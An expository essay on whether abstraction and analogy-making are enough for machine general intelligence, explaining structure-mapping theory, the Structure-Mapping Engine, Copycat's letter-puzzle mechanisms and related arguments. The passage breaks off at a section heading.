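# Whether Abstraction and Analogy-Making Are Enough for General Intelligence in Machines

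## The claim and the argument behind it

Analogy-making is the ability to notice that two situations work in the same way even when they look nothing alike. Psychologists often treat it as one kind of reasoning among others, but some cognitive scientists, most notably Douglas Hofstadter, hold that it is the core of human thought. If thinking is mostly analogy-making, a computer that could find new relations between concepts might count as generally intelligent for that reason alone. General intelligence here means, roughly, competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

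An analogy is a likeness between two situations in how their parts relate, whatever the parts look like. For example, to explain why carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, Sterman and colleagues at MIT compare it to water in a bathtub, an analogy that Gentner and Smith (2012) analyze in detail in *Analogical Reasoning*. The water level rises as long as more water enters from the tap than leaves through the drain. Likewise, carbon dioxide builds up as long as emissions add more of it than other processes remove. The bathtub is the source, the familiar situation that the analogy draws on, and the atmosphere is the target, the less familiar situation to which it applies. A relation is a way in which parts stand to one another, such as one flow exceeding another or one thing causing another. The mapping matches parts and relations of the source to parts and relations of the target: tap to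 emissions, drain to removal, and water level to the amount of gas. Anyone who knows that a tub empties only when the drain outpaces the tap can then infer that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal outpaces emissions.

A student who has understood the comparison may then set aside the water and gas and keep only the pattern of a stock with an inflow and an outflow, which also fits money in a bank account. This is an example of abstraction, which means forming or using a concept that keeps what several cases share and drops the rest.

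A short letter puzzle has the same parts. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? The usual answer is ijl. The source is abc with its change, the target is ijk, and the mapping pairs a with i, b with j and c with k. The relation that matters is "next letter in the alphabet", and the abstraction is "replace the last letter by the one after it". Another rule, "replace the last letter by d", fits the example equally well and gives ijd, but most people find that answer poor because d has no particular connection with ijk. Hofstadter invented puzzles of this kind, and Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, lists some harder ones. With ppqqrrss as the target, the solver has to treat each pair of letters like a single letter in abc.

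Abstraction and analogy support each other, which is why the argument about machines covers both. According to Gentner (2025) in *Analogy*, comparing two cases makes their common structure stand out, and people may then store that structure as an abstract schema, especially if it is given a name. Mitchell also describes the reverse, in which someone who already has the concept of a bridge extends it by analogy to a bridge loan, the bridge of a song, or bridging the gender gap.

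### Central, necessary, sufficient

People tend to confuse three claims about the ability to abstract and make analogies. The centrality claim is that analogy-making is the core of human thought. The necessity claim is that nothing could be generally intelligent without it. The sufficiency claim is that being able to abstract and make analogies is enough to make a machine generally intelligent. The first claim is about people, while the other two are about anything that might think.

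Even strong evidence that people think by analogy leaves open whether a machine would have to, and whether a machine that did would need anything else. Something can be central to how one system works without being enough to make it work, and other systems may do the same job without it. An engine is central to a car, but the car also needs wheels, steering and fuel. Flapping is central to the way birds fly, but airliners fly without it.

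Writers on analogy disagree about how central it is to thought. Hofstadter makes about the strongest claim possible, that "analogy is everything, or very nearly so", though he admits in the same essay that this view may be too ambitious and even "somewhat wrong". The psychologist Keith Holyoak also regards analogy as a defining feature of human thought, but not the only one. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, he names three capacities that set people apart from other animals: thinking about relations, communicating by language, and understanding other minds. He says these capacities support one another but depend on separate neural pathways. If he is right, a machine with analogy alone would have only one of the three.

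François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of abstraction puzzles for machines, comes closest to claiming that abstraction and analogy-making are enough for general intelligence. In the textbook Deep Learning with Python, Chollet argues that intelligence is essentially the ability to extract reusable abstractions from experience and recombine them on the spot to model a new situation. Chollet also makes efficiency a condition, so a system that needs hundreds of thousands of hours of practice to learn a skill would not count as very intelligent, whatever it can do afterward.

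### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning that leads from human thought to intelligent machines is this:

1. Analogy-making, with the abstraction it brings, is the core of human thought.
2. Whatever is the core of human thought is enough for general intelligence.
3. A computer could have it.

So such a computer would be generally intelligent.

The first two premises together imply the sufficiency claim, and the third adds that it applies to something people could build. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and each term keeps the same meaning throughout. A shift in the meaning of a term is the first problem to check for.

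"Core" might mean something present in every act of thought, which is roughly what Hofstadter argues for. Premise 2 then looks weak, because blood flow to the brain is also present in every act of thought and nobody thinks it is enough for intelligence. "Core" might instead mean the part that does everything essential, so that the rest is dispensable. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but premise 1 becomes very hard to establish, because it can be true only if Holyoak's picture of several capacities working together is wrong.

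The meaning of "analogy" shifts in a similar way. On a narrow reading, it is the mapping of relations between two distinct situations, as with the bathtub. On a broad reading, it is any inexact match between something new and something in memory, so even recognising a chair as a chair counts. The broad reading makes it much easier to believe that analogy is everywhere in thought, but the usual tests for machines, with letters or figures, cover only the narrow kind. Someone who accepts premise 1 on the broad reading and then cites a test score to support premise 3 is therefore using "analogy" in two different senses.

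There is still a decent case for premise 2, based on ideas in Deep Learning with Python. Chollet supposes that nothing a creature meets is wholly new, because the world repeats a fairly small stock of patterns in endless combinations. A mind that could pick out and recombine those patterns would therefore have the means to acquire its other skills. But Gentner points out that inferences drawn from an analogy are not guaranteed to be true, so the reasoner has to check them against what is already known about the target and, often, against a goal. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about whether knowledge, goals and checking are part of analogy-making or have to come from somewhere else.

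Doubts about premise 2 are independent of doubts about premise 3. A similar distinction applies to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the claim that the test is a good one from the claim that a suitably programmed computer could pass it. The cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that passing would be sufficient for intelligence but thought that no machine would ever pass. Similarly, one could accept that analogy-making is sufficient for general intelligence but think that no machine will ever do it.

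### What intelligence is, or a sign of it

The conclusion also comes in two versions. On the constitutive version, being intelligent is being able to abstract and make analogies, so if a machine can do this, there is nothing further to discover about whether it is intelligent. On the evidential version, the ability is a good sign of intelligence, but a machine could have it without being intelligent, just as a person can have a fever without an infection.

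The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes a behaviourist and an inductive interpretation of Turing's test. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think, while on the inductive view success in the game is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. The standard objection to the behaviourist interpretation is Ned Block's imaginary creature Blockhead. It looks human and looks up every action in an enormous table that has a response to every possible input, and Block judged that it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

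Blockhead does not refute the constitutive claim about analogy, because that claim is about making analogies, and a table that prints ijl after ijk has not made one. It is a more serious problem for the evidential version, though how serious depends on the size of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. A fluent talker therefore could not be such a table, but a table could hold the answers to a fixed set of small puzzles, so solving them does not rule out a lookup table.

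Shortcuts of this kind have fooled researchers. Raven's Progressive Matrices are intelligence-test problems in which the solver works out how figures change across a grid and picks the missing figure from eight candidates. RAVEN is a large machine-readable set of similar problems, whose designers made each wrong answer by altering one attribute of the right one. As Mitchell recounts, Hu and colleagues noticed that the right answer was therefore the candidate with the most common shape, shading and size. They trained a network on the eight candidates alone, without the grid of figures it was supposed to compare, and it scored about 90 percent. College students who saw the whole problem scored about 84 percent.

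Chollet holds that intelligence consists of abstraction and recombination, and that a high score on Chollet's own puzzles is only a sign of it. OpenAI's model o3 passed the nominal human baseline on the first version of those puzzles in December 2024. *Deep Learning with Python* credited o3 with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge, but denied that the result settled the question of general intelligence. Chollet's view of intelligence is compatible with this caution about tests, and most of the evidence about machines consists of test scores.

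### Who raised the question about machines

Researchers have wanted machines to form abstractions since the field began. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, John McCarthy and colleagues listed forming "abstractions and concepts" among the things they hoped to get machines to do. Within a decade, there was a program that solved analogy problems. Evans (1962), *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric Analogy Problems*, an MIT memo, described the program while it was still being built, and Evans (1964), *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, gave a full account.

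The program, ANALOGY, took college intelligence test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five answers?" In one of them, figure A shows a dot above a triangle with a small rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a dot above a shape with a Z inside it. The first half of the program split each drawing into objects, identified relations such as "inside", "above" and "left of", and calculated which objects it could rotate, resize or reflect to produce others. The second half wrote a rule that turns A into B, then loosened it just enough for the same rule to turn C into exactly one of the answers. If several loosened rules did this, the program kept the one that preserved the most detail. Here that rule was, in effect, "remove the dot and move the inner object to the left of the outer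 one". The program chose the same answer as everyone Evans had consulted. In the terms above, A and B are the source, C is the target, and the loosened rule is an abstraction.

Evans chose these problems partly because test-makers used them as a "touchstone of intelligence". He estimated that the program, which had never been run on a complete test, could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions on a standard one. Median scores for college-preparatory students ran from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. A person typed in each drawing for the program as a list of coordinates and curves, though Evans thought a quite unintelligent program could have done this.

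ANALOGY is a problem for anyone who accepts the sufficiency claim on the narrow reading. By 1964 the program could map relations between distinct situations about as well as a high-school student, at least on one kind of question, but it could do nothing else. A defender of the claim has to say that this was not analogy-making in the full sense, perhaps because the program used a fixed vocabulary of shapes and relations that its programmer had chosen. That reply is fair, but it means premise 3 now requires a machine that can make analogies about anything, in terms it finds for itself.

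Hofstadter took up that harder project. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he sketched a program for Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver must say what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. The sketch grew into a general design for programs that build their own representation of a situation while they look for the analogy. Mitchell, then a high-school mathematics teacher in New York, read the book, sought out Hofstadter and persuaded him to take her on as an intern, as she told Quanta Magazine in *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. The two spent six years on Copycat, a program for the letter puzzles.

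By 2021 Mitchell was arguing that the rest of the field had neglected the subject. Her review of that year concluded that no AI system was close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. In the interview with Quanta Magazine she called analogy a fundamental mechanism of thought. She gave the example of a network that has seen millions of pictures of bridges and can recognise a new one over a river, but can't extend the concept to bridging the gender gap. She said she didn't think systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, would learn such abstraction from enough text, although some people expected them to.

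She thought analogy was necessary for machines to become humanlike, but she did not say it would be enough. She also suspected that a machine might need some kind of body before it could make humanlike analogies. Her description of the machines has become outdated faster than her view of the mind. Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that language models already solve novel analogy problems at roughly the level of college students. The more reliably machines have the ability that premise 3 requires, the more the argument depends on premise 2.

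## Analogy as the matching of relations

Evans's program had a rule for choosing among five answers, but no general account of what makes one analogy better than another. Gentner (1983) proposed one in *Structure-Mapping*, and structure-mapping theory is still the standard version of the narrow reading. Gentner was responding to the idea that two things are alike to the degree that they share features, which works reasonably well for ordinary likeness but badly for analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and the fact that both tend to be cylindrical doesn't make the analogy any better. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

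### Attributes, relations and systems of relations

The theory starts from a person's mental description of a situation, which consists of objects and statements about them. An attribute is a property of one object, as in LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects statements, so CAUSE(COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)) means that x collides with y, which causes y to strike z. According to Gentner, people who understand an analogy drop the attributes of the source's objects and try to keep the relations.

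Logic alone does not determine what counts as an attribute and what counts as a relation. A large mouse is large compared with other mice, so LARGE could count as a hidden relation. A logician can also rewrite any relation as a property of a single thing. Gentner answers that the descriptions should record how people actually think of a situation. That is reasonable in psychology, but it means that anyone applying the theory must first know how the person or machine has divided up the situation.

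Three constraints then govern the mapping. One-to-one correspondence means that each item in the source matches at most one item in the target, and vice versa. Parallel connectivity means that if two relations match, the things they relate must also match, role by role. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." When the two chases are matched, the chasers must correspond (Fido to Fluffy), and so must the animals chased (Fluffy to Squeaky). Fluffy appears in both sentences but cannot correspond to itself, because the first Fluffy is already matched to Squeaky and the second to Fido.

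The remaining constraint, systematicity, is a preference for connected systems of relations over isolated facts. Suppose someone explains how a warm house loses heat in winter by saying that heat is like water. The listener knows that a vessel of water has a lid on top and that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. Either fact could carry over to the house, but only the second helps explain how the house loses heat.

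Gentner could have built a preference for causes into the theory, but thought that this would limit analogy too much. Causal knowledge is usually more deeply nested than plain description, because CAUSE takes other statements as its arguments. A rule that favours nested structure therefore tends to select causes without depending on what any statement is about. Gentner wanted the rules to be independent of content because an analogy has to be able to convey something new, even something implausible, just as grammar lets people understand "Man bites dog".

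The same terms can be used to classify other kinds of comparison. "That star system is like ours" is a literal similarity, because both attributes and relations match. "A sunflower looks like the sun" is a mere appearance match, because only attributes match. Gentner regards analogy and literal similarity as two ends of a continuum, since both involve matching relations and differ only in how many attributes also match. Her theory therefore partly fits the broad reading of analogy, although its best-known examples all compare distant subjects.

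People seem to interpret analogies roughly as the theory predicts. In one set of studies that Gentner describes, participants wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges classed each statement as an attribute or a relation. Relations dominated, much more than when the same participants described the objects. Participants also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, list later experiments in which people preferred one-to-one matches and trusted inferences more when higher-order relations supported them. These results support the theory as an account of how people map one thing onto another, but they don't show how much of thinking consists of such mapping.

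### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, now superseded, in which electrons orbit a nucleus as planets orbit the sun. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, wrote out both sides for a computer. Their descriptions come to this:

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)) | GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)) |
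| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
| REVOLVE-AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVE-AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
| CAUSE(AND(GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)), ATTRACTS(sun, planet)), REVOLVE-AROUND(planet, sun)) | no counterpart |
| CAUSE(GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)), ATTRACTS(sun, planet)) | CAUSE(OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)), ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)) |
| GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet)) | no counterpart |

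The statements in the first three rows can all belong to one mapping. If REVOLVE-AROUND in the solar system matches REVOLVE-AROUND in the atom, then by parallel connectivity the planet corresponds to the electron and the sun to the nucleus. Matching the statements about attraction and mass requires the same pairs.

In the fourth row, the source has a statement that the target lacks, but every part of it already has a partner. Replacing sun with nucleus and planet with electron gives a new statement about the atom:

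CAUSE(AND(GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)), ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)), REVOLVE-AROUND(electron, nucleus))

By analogy, the electron goes around the nucleus because the nucleus attracts it and is heavier. Gentner and colleagues call this kind of suggestion a candidate inference.

The sun is also yellow, and hotter than its planets. The analogy leaves out colour because it is an attribute. The difference in temperature is a relation of the same form as the difference in mass, and only systematicity excludes it. Mass belongs to the system of relations that explains the orbit. The gravitational force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/R², where R is the distance between them, and the same force equals each body's mass times its acceleration. The lighter body therefore accelerates more and moves more. In the atom, the force depends on the two charges instead, but it falls off with distance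 in the same way and again accelerates the lighter body more. Temperature appears in neither set of equations. Gentner assumes only that people have some sense of which facts are connected, not that they know the equations.

### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer and colleagues built a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) to simulate the theory. SME takes two descriptions like those in the table and returns the possible mappings between them, each with a score and a set of inferences.

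SME begins by making local matches without checking whether they fit together. It pairs any two statements that use the same relation, and then pairs their arguments. Names of relations have to be identical, but names of quantities such as MASS and TEMPERATURE do not. So the statement that the sun is hotter than the planet pairs with the statement that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, because both use GREATER. The sun's mass pairs with the nucleus's mass and also, for the moment, with the electron's. The two CAUSE statements in the fifth row also share a name, but GRAVITY has no match in OPPOSITE-SIGN, so SME discards that pair.

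Next, SME groups the local matches into consistent clusters. For each match, it works out which objects the mapping must then pair and which other matches it must exclude. Then it starts from the highest match in each structure and, if nothing beneath that match conflicts, keeps the whole structure as a cluster. The matches for mass, attraction and revolution each yield a cluster that pairs the sun with the nucleus. So does the match between temperature and mass.

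SME then merges clusters into global mappings, beginning with those that belong to the same larger structure in the source. The mass, attraction and revolution clusters merge because they all fall under a single CAUSE statement about the solar system. The temperature cluster goes into a separate mapping, because adding it to the first would use the atom's difference in mass a second time and break one-to-one correspondence. A third mapping pairs the sun's mass with the electron's and the planet's with the nucleus's.

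SME chooses among the three mappings by score. A match between two relations earns 0.5 for having the same name, 0.4 if their arguments could match and 0.3 if they are equally deeply nested. SME combines these so that the total never exceeds 1. For the two REVOLVE-AROUND statements, this gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79. The match then passes 80 percent of its score, about 0.63, to each pair of objects beneath it. A pair of objects receives support from every matched relation it takes part in, and a relation receives support from any matched higher-order relation above it. This favors systematic mappings. The score of a global mapping is the sum of the scores of its matches. The standard interpretation scored 6.03, the one based on temperature 4.04, and the crossed one 1.87.

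For each mapping, SME looks for higher-level source statements that contain matched material but have no counterpart in the target, and copies them into the target with the objects replaced. This is how it arrives at the explanation of the electron's orbit. If an object has no counterpart, SME inserts a placeholder. A learning program called PHINEAS used SME to explain how a hot horseshoe cools in water by comparing it with water flowing through a pipe, and concluded that heat must flow along some unidentified path. Falkenhainer and colleagues compare this path with the ether, a medium that physicists once wrongly thought light needed because other kinds of waves need one.

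The copying rule can go wrong for the atom too. Falkenhainer and colleagues report only the inference about the orbit, but by the same rule the gravity statement should also carry over. Gravity would then make the nucleus attract the electron, although the description of the atom already gives electric charge as the cause. SME checks whether an inference merely reverses the arguments of something already in the target, but it lacks the knowledge of physics needed to choose charge over gravity.

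Another experiment indicates how much SME depends on the wording of its descriptions. SME compared water flowing from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. Under the usual rules, it made 14 local matches and three global mappings. When Falkenhainer and colleagues let any predicate match any other, it made 74 local matches and 26 global mappings, four of which tied for first place. One of those four matched the beaker's diameter with the coffee's being liquid. Using the same names on both sides therefore greatly reduces the number of matches SME has to consider, which is part of why Hofstadter and others charge that the people who write the descriptions do the real thinking.

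Gentner and Forbus reply that for the past two decades other programs have mostly computed the descriptions from language or pictures. They also allow relations with different names to match if a more general relation covers both. For instance, "Fido raced around after Fluffy" can match "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" once both are described as cases of pursuing.

SME's rankings resemble people's on at least some material. In one story, a hawk named Karla survives a hunter's badly made arrows, gives the hunter feathers for them, and wins a promise that the hunter will never shoot at hawks again. In a second, a small country survives a neighbour's badly aimed missiles, sells the neighbour its computers, and wins a promise of peace. In a third, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who shoots it anyway. SME's analogy rules scored the country story 22.4 as a match for Karla's and the eagle story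 16.8, and people also judged stories like the country one to be the sounder matches. But there were only five such sets of stories, and the researchers did the encoding themselves.

### How comparison produces abstraction

A mapping also gives the reasoner a schema to reuse. Aligning the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron shows that in both cases a heavier body attracts a lighter one, which revolves around it. Replacing the particular objects with "central body" and "orbiting body" yields the schema, which physicists would call a central force system. In Gentner's terms, applying a schema is almost the same operation as drawing an analogy. The difference is that a schema contains none of the details, such as the sun's yellow color, that a mapping must discard.

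Gentner suggests that learners often go from close comparisons to distant ones and then to a general law. Gentner and Forbus watched one person try to understand how water behaves in a narrowed pipe. The person first thought of a constricted hose, later of a train changing speed and balls bouncing off walls, and finally of Bernoulli's principle, that the water speeds up and its pressure drops where the pipe narrows. This is a single informal observation, but there is a reason to expect the pattern. Close comparisons come to mind easily, but the two cases share so much that it is hard to tell which features matter. In a distant comparison, the cases share little besides their relations, so the schema is easier to see.

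Programs can form schemas in the same way. SEQL and its successor SAGE use SME to compare examples one after another and keep the structure that similar examples share. SAGE also keeps a probability for each statement, so one unusual example need not distort the schema. Forbus and colleagues compare SEQL with seven-month-old infants, who picked up a simple grammar-like pattern after hearing 16 examples three times each. SEQL learned a structural pattern from the same number of examples, while neural network models of the time needed orders of magnitude more. On Chollet's view that intelligence requires efficient learning, this supports comparison as a way to learn, though the pattern was very simple.

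### Adding meaning and purpose

Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard agree with Gentner that structure matters but deny that it alone determines the mapping. Their overview *Analog mind* calls their view the multiconstraint theory and groups the constraints under similarity, structure and purpose. Similarity includes how close in meaning the compared things or relations are, and purpose covers what the reasoner wants the analogy for. Holyoak had earlier defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal".

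The constraints are soft, so each one favors some matches without forbidding the rest. SME forbids any mapping that breaks one-to-one correspondence, whereas Holyoak and Thagard's program, ACME, treats possible matches as units in a network. Compatible matches strengthen one another, incompatible ones weaken one another, and matches that are close in meaning or important to the goal get extra support. The network settles on the set of matches that best satisfies the constraints overall, even if it doesn't satisfy each one perfectly.

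Gentner also gives goals a role, but only before and after the mapping. A goal can affect which facts a person thinks of beforehand, and it can help them decide afterward whether the result is useful. *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1996) sets out the multiconstraint claim that goals act during the mapping as well. The two accounts differ when structure does not settle a match. Suppose one office has a manager with two assistants and another has a manager with one. Structure alone might not determine which of the two assistants corresponds to the one. A reader who wants to predict a promotion, and knows that only one of the pair is ambitious, has a reason to choose between them. On Holyoak and Thagard's account, that reason helps to form the mapping, while on Gentner's, the reader uses it to select among mappings already made.

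Whether purposes shape analogical mapping matters to the claim that abstraction and analogy-making are enough for general intelligence. If mapping is a separate process that uses only structure, a machine could do it without having any purposes of its own. But if purposes help shape a mapping, then analogy-making in the full human sense already includes part of what critics say it lacks. This makes the claim easier to defend, but mostly because "analogy" then covers more of the mind.

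### One stage of several

SME goes further than Evans's program because it can take descriptions of anything. With CogSketch, which computes the descriptions from drawings, it also solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, and Gentner and Forbus report a score at the 61st percentile. Yet nobody calls SME intelligent. On its own, it has no facts beyond the two descriptions it receives, and it does nothing with its conclusions. On the narrow reading, it is therefore even clearer evidence against the sufficiency claim than Evans's program.

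A defender of the claim can answer that SME performs only part of the job. A full analogy has about five stages:

1. Retrieval, in which a situation reminds the reasoner of a useful source.
2. Mapping, in which the reasoner matches source and target.
3. Inference, in which something known about the source suggests something new about the target.
4. Evaluation, in which the reasoner checks whether the suggestion is true and useful.
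5. Learning, in which the reasoner keeps the shared structure for later.

Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. Falkenhainer and colleagues treat mapping and inference as one stage and describe SME as a model of that stage alone, with a score for structure added. *Analogical reasoning and modeling in the sciences* lists learning as a separate stage, called consolidation. However the process is divided, someone gave SME the solar system as the source, whereas a physicist puzzling over the atom would have had to think of it from among everything else they knew.

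That is a good answer for the SME of 1989, but researchers have since built most of the other stages. For retrieval, MAC/FAC makes a quick, rough search of memory and then runs SME on the few candidates that remain. SAGE handles learning. Forbus and colleagues combined these programs with SME in a larger system, Companion, which they trained and tested on part of the Advanced Placement Physics exam. From one or two worked examples, it learned something it could apply to new problems. They have also used structure-mapping programs to model moral decisions and changes in people's concepts. These programs cover a fair range for one family, but they are still far from the general competence that the sufficiency claim implies, so missing stages no longer explain the whole shortfall. A defender of the claim now has to argue that Companion carries out the stages too poorly, or that it works from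 descriptions that contain too little detail.

Evaluation is the hardest stage to count as analogy. Under the criteria in Gentner's encyclopedia entry, inferences must fit together structurally, not contradict what is known about the target, and, when there is a goal, be relevant to it. SME can check structure. But to reject the inference that gravity holds the atom together, a machine must know about electric charge and treat that knowledge as a reason against the inference. It could have learned about charge through earlier analogies, but it still has to test its conclusion against the facts, and aligning the conclusion with another case does not show whether it is true.

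## Copycat and analogy as perception

SME compares descriptions that a person or another program has prepared. Hofstadter and Mitchell designed Copycat to build descriptions as well as compare them. It solves letter puzzles like the one in which abc changes to abd, and it begins with almost no description of them.

*The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle: if aabc changes to aabd, what does ijkk change to? Replacing the rightmost letter with the next letter of the alphabet gives ijkl, but most people find that crude because it splits up the two k's. They would rather change both, which gives ijll. Some people also want to match the double a with the double k. These pairs are at opposite ends of their strings, so c is then matched with i. Going from the k's to the i, the alphabet runs backward, so the i changes to the letter before it,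 which gives hjkk.

Hofstadter and Mitchell use the term conceptual slippage for cases where one concept is replaced by a related one as a person carries an idea from one situation to another. In the answer ijll, "letter" slips to "group of letters". In the answer hjkk, "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". A slippage needs something in the situation to prompt it, which they call pressure. With plain abc and ijk, reading the target backward would give hjk, which looks bizarre because nothing in the puzzle suggests reading it that way.

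Slippage also happens outside puzzles. In *Metacat*, a doctoral thesis on a successor to Copycat, Marshall (1999) recalls standing at a picnic table with a frisbee in hand when the paper plates had run out. Marshall suddenly saw the frisbee as a plate, without deliberately comparing the two. Hofstadter's group treats this as high-level perception, the process by which a situation calls up the concepts that fit it. It ranges from simple cases, such as recognizing one's own mother, to abstract ones, such as recognizing a tangle of people and choices as a Catch-22. If analogy-making belongs in this range, a program that matches finished descriptions models only the last part of the process.

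### How Copycat works

Copycat has about 60 concepts, arranged in a network called the Slipnet. They include the 26 letters, a few small numbers, and ideas such as successor, leftmost, group and opposite. Links join related concepts, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept slips into the other. Each link is labeled with another concept, and it shortens during a run when that concept becomes active. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor. Matching the left end of one string with the right end of another activates "opposite", so the program becomes more likely to exchange successor for predecessor too.

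Each concept also has a fixed depth, a number for how far it is from anything directly visible. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Hofstadter and Mitchell made deep concepts stay active longer and resist slipping because they think good analogies preserve deep concepts while superficial ones vary. Their ranking often, but not always, agrees with Gentner's, in which relations are more abstract than attributes. For example, being the first letter of the alphabet is an attribute, but they rank it deeper than the relation "successor" because it is harder to notice.

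The program builds its description of a puzzle in the Workspace, a kind of short-term memory. At first the Workspace contains little more than the letters, their order, and which ones are at the ends. The program then adds bonds between neighboring letters, collects bonded letters into groups, and builds bridges between items that play similar roles in different strings. A bridge between aa and kk would record that both are pairs of identical letters and that "leftmost" has slipped to "rightmost".

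Small pieces of code called codelets do all of this. One might check whether two neighbors are the same letter, another might estimate how well a bond between them would fit the existing structures, and a third might build the bond. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, each with an urgency that affects its chance of running next. No central part of the program directs them. For example, when a codelet finds a successor bond, it activates the concept "successor", which adds codelets that search for more successor bonds.

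Copycat chooses its next step partly at random. Hofstadter and Mitchell explain that if the most urgent codelet always ran first, the less urgent ones would never run, and a single strong hint would outweigh many weak ones pointing the same way. Weighted random choice divides effort among lines of exploration in proportion to their promise. Copycat makes quick checks in many directions and slower ones only where the quick checks have gone well. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this method the parallel terraced scan.

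A number called the temperature sets how random the program's choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as the program builds more coherent structure. If one letter is twice as salient as another, a codelet at a middling temperature is twice as likely to choose it. At a very high temperature the two letters have almost equal chances, and at a very low one the more salient letter is far more than twice as likely to be chosen. So Copycat explores widely when it has built little structure and mostly keeps to its interpretation once it has a good one. If that interpretation fails, the temperature can rise again.

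### From xyz to wyz

If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the one after it, but no letter comes after z. Many people answer xya, as if the alphabet were a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out by giving z no successor in Copycat's alphabet, so that anyone who follows the obvious rule has to find another way of looking at the puzzle.

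In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter trace a run in which the program succeeds. Codelets start by building bonds within the strings and a bridge from c to z, since both are rightmost, and the temperature drops from 100 to 76. The change from c to d has activated the concept "successor", so the program tends to read the strings from left to right. By the time the temperature reaches 71, the program has rejected a possible predecessor bond between z and y in favor of a successor bond. Copycat then groups abc and xyz as two forward runs of letters and matches a with x, b with y and c with z. Its rule is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". These structures all fit together, and the temperature is almost zero.

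The program cannot apply this rule to z. The temperature jumps back to 100, which makes existing structures easier to break, and the bridge from a to x breaks. Since z caused the failure, the concept Z becomes highly active. It activates "last in the alphabet", which activates "first in the alphabet".

After some failed attempts, a codelet proposes a bridge from a to z. This needs two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". Earlier in the run, "first" and "last" had seemed irrelevant and too far apart to support a bridge. Now the program keeps the bridge and rebuilds its description of xyz around it, so that xyz starts at the end of the alphabet and runs backward, just as abc starts at the beginning and runs forward. The temperature falls to 60 and then much lower. The counterpart of c is now x, and the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor".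 The letter before x is w, so Copycat answers wyz.

Solving the puzzle depends on matching a with z, and that match rests on a property of each letter. Gentner's theory predicts that people will drop such attributes, and these two also differ, since a is the first letter of the alphabet and z is the last. SME could make the match if someone had described both letters as endpoints of the alphabet, using one name for the relation, but that person would already have had the insight.

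In the version that Mitchell and Hofstadter describe, Copycat seldom answers wyz, because on most runs the bridge from a to z either never forms or soon breaks. More common answers are xyd, which replaces the last letter with d, and xyz, which changes only c's and so leaves the string unchanged. Another is yyz, which replaces the leftmost letter with its successor. This answer has half of the insight, since "rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost" but "successor" has not slipped to "predecessor".

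A rare answer in Copycat can still be a good one. After building the temperature mechanism, Hofstadter and Mitchell realized that the final temperature could serve as a rough rating of the answer, because it is low when plenty of coherent structure supports the answer. An answer's frequency then indicates how obvious it is, while its final temperature indicates how satisfying it is. A later Python version of Copycat, published by fargonauts, prints both figures. In its sample output for ten runs with ppqqrr as the target, ppqqss appears six times with an average final temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times with an average of 37.3, so the more obvious answer is also the better one. With xyz, however, the answer wyz is rare but satisfying, since the run that produced it ended at a low temperature.

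Copycat's resemblance to people is less certain. Burns and Holyoak (1994) compared it with ACME, a program by Holyoak and Thagard. They credit Copycat with some success in matching human data but find it unclear which of its features are responsible. They also point out that the programs were hard to compare because their designers built them for different problems.

### The case against ready-made descriptions

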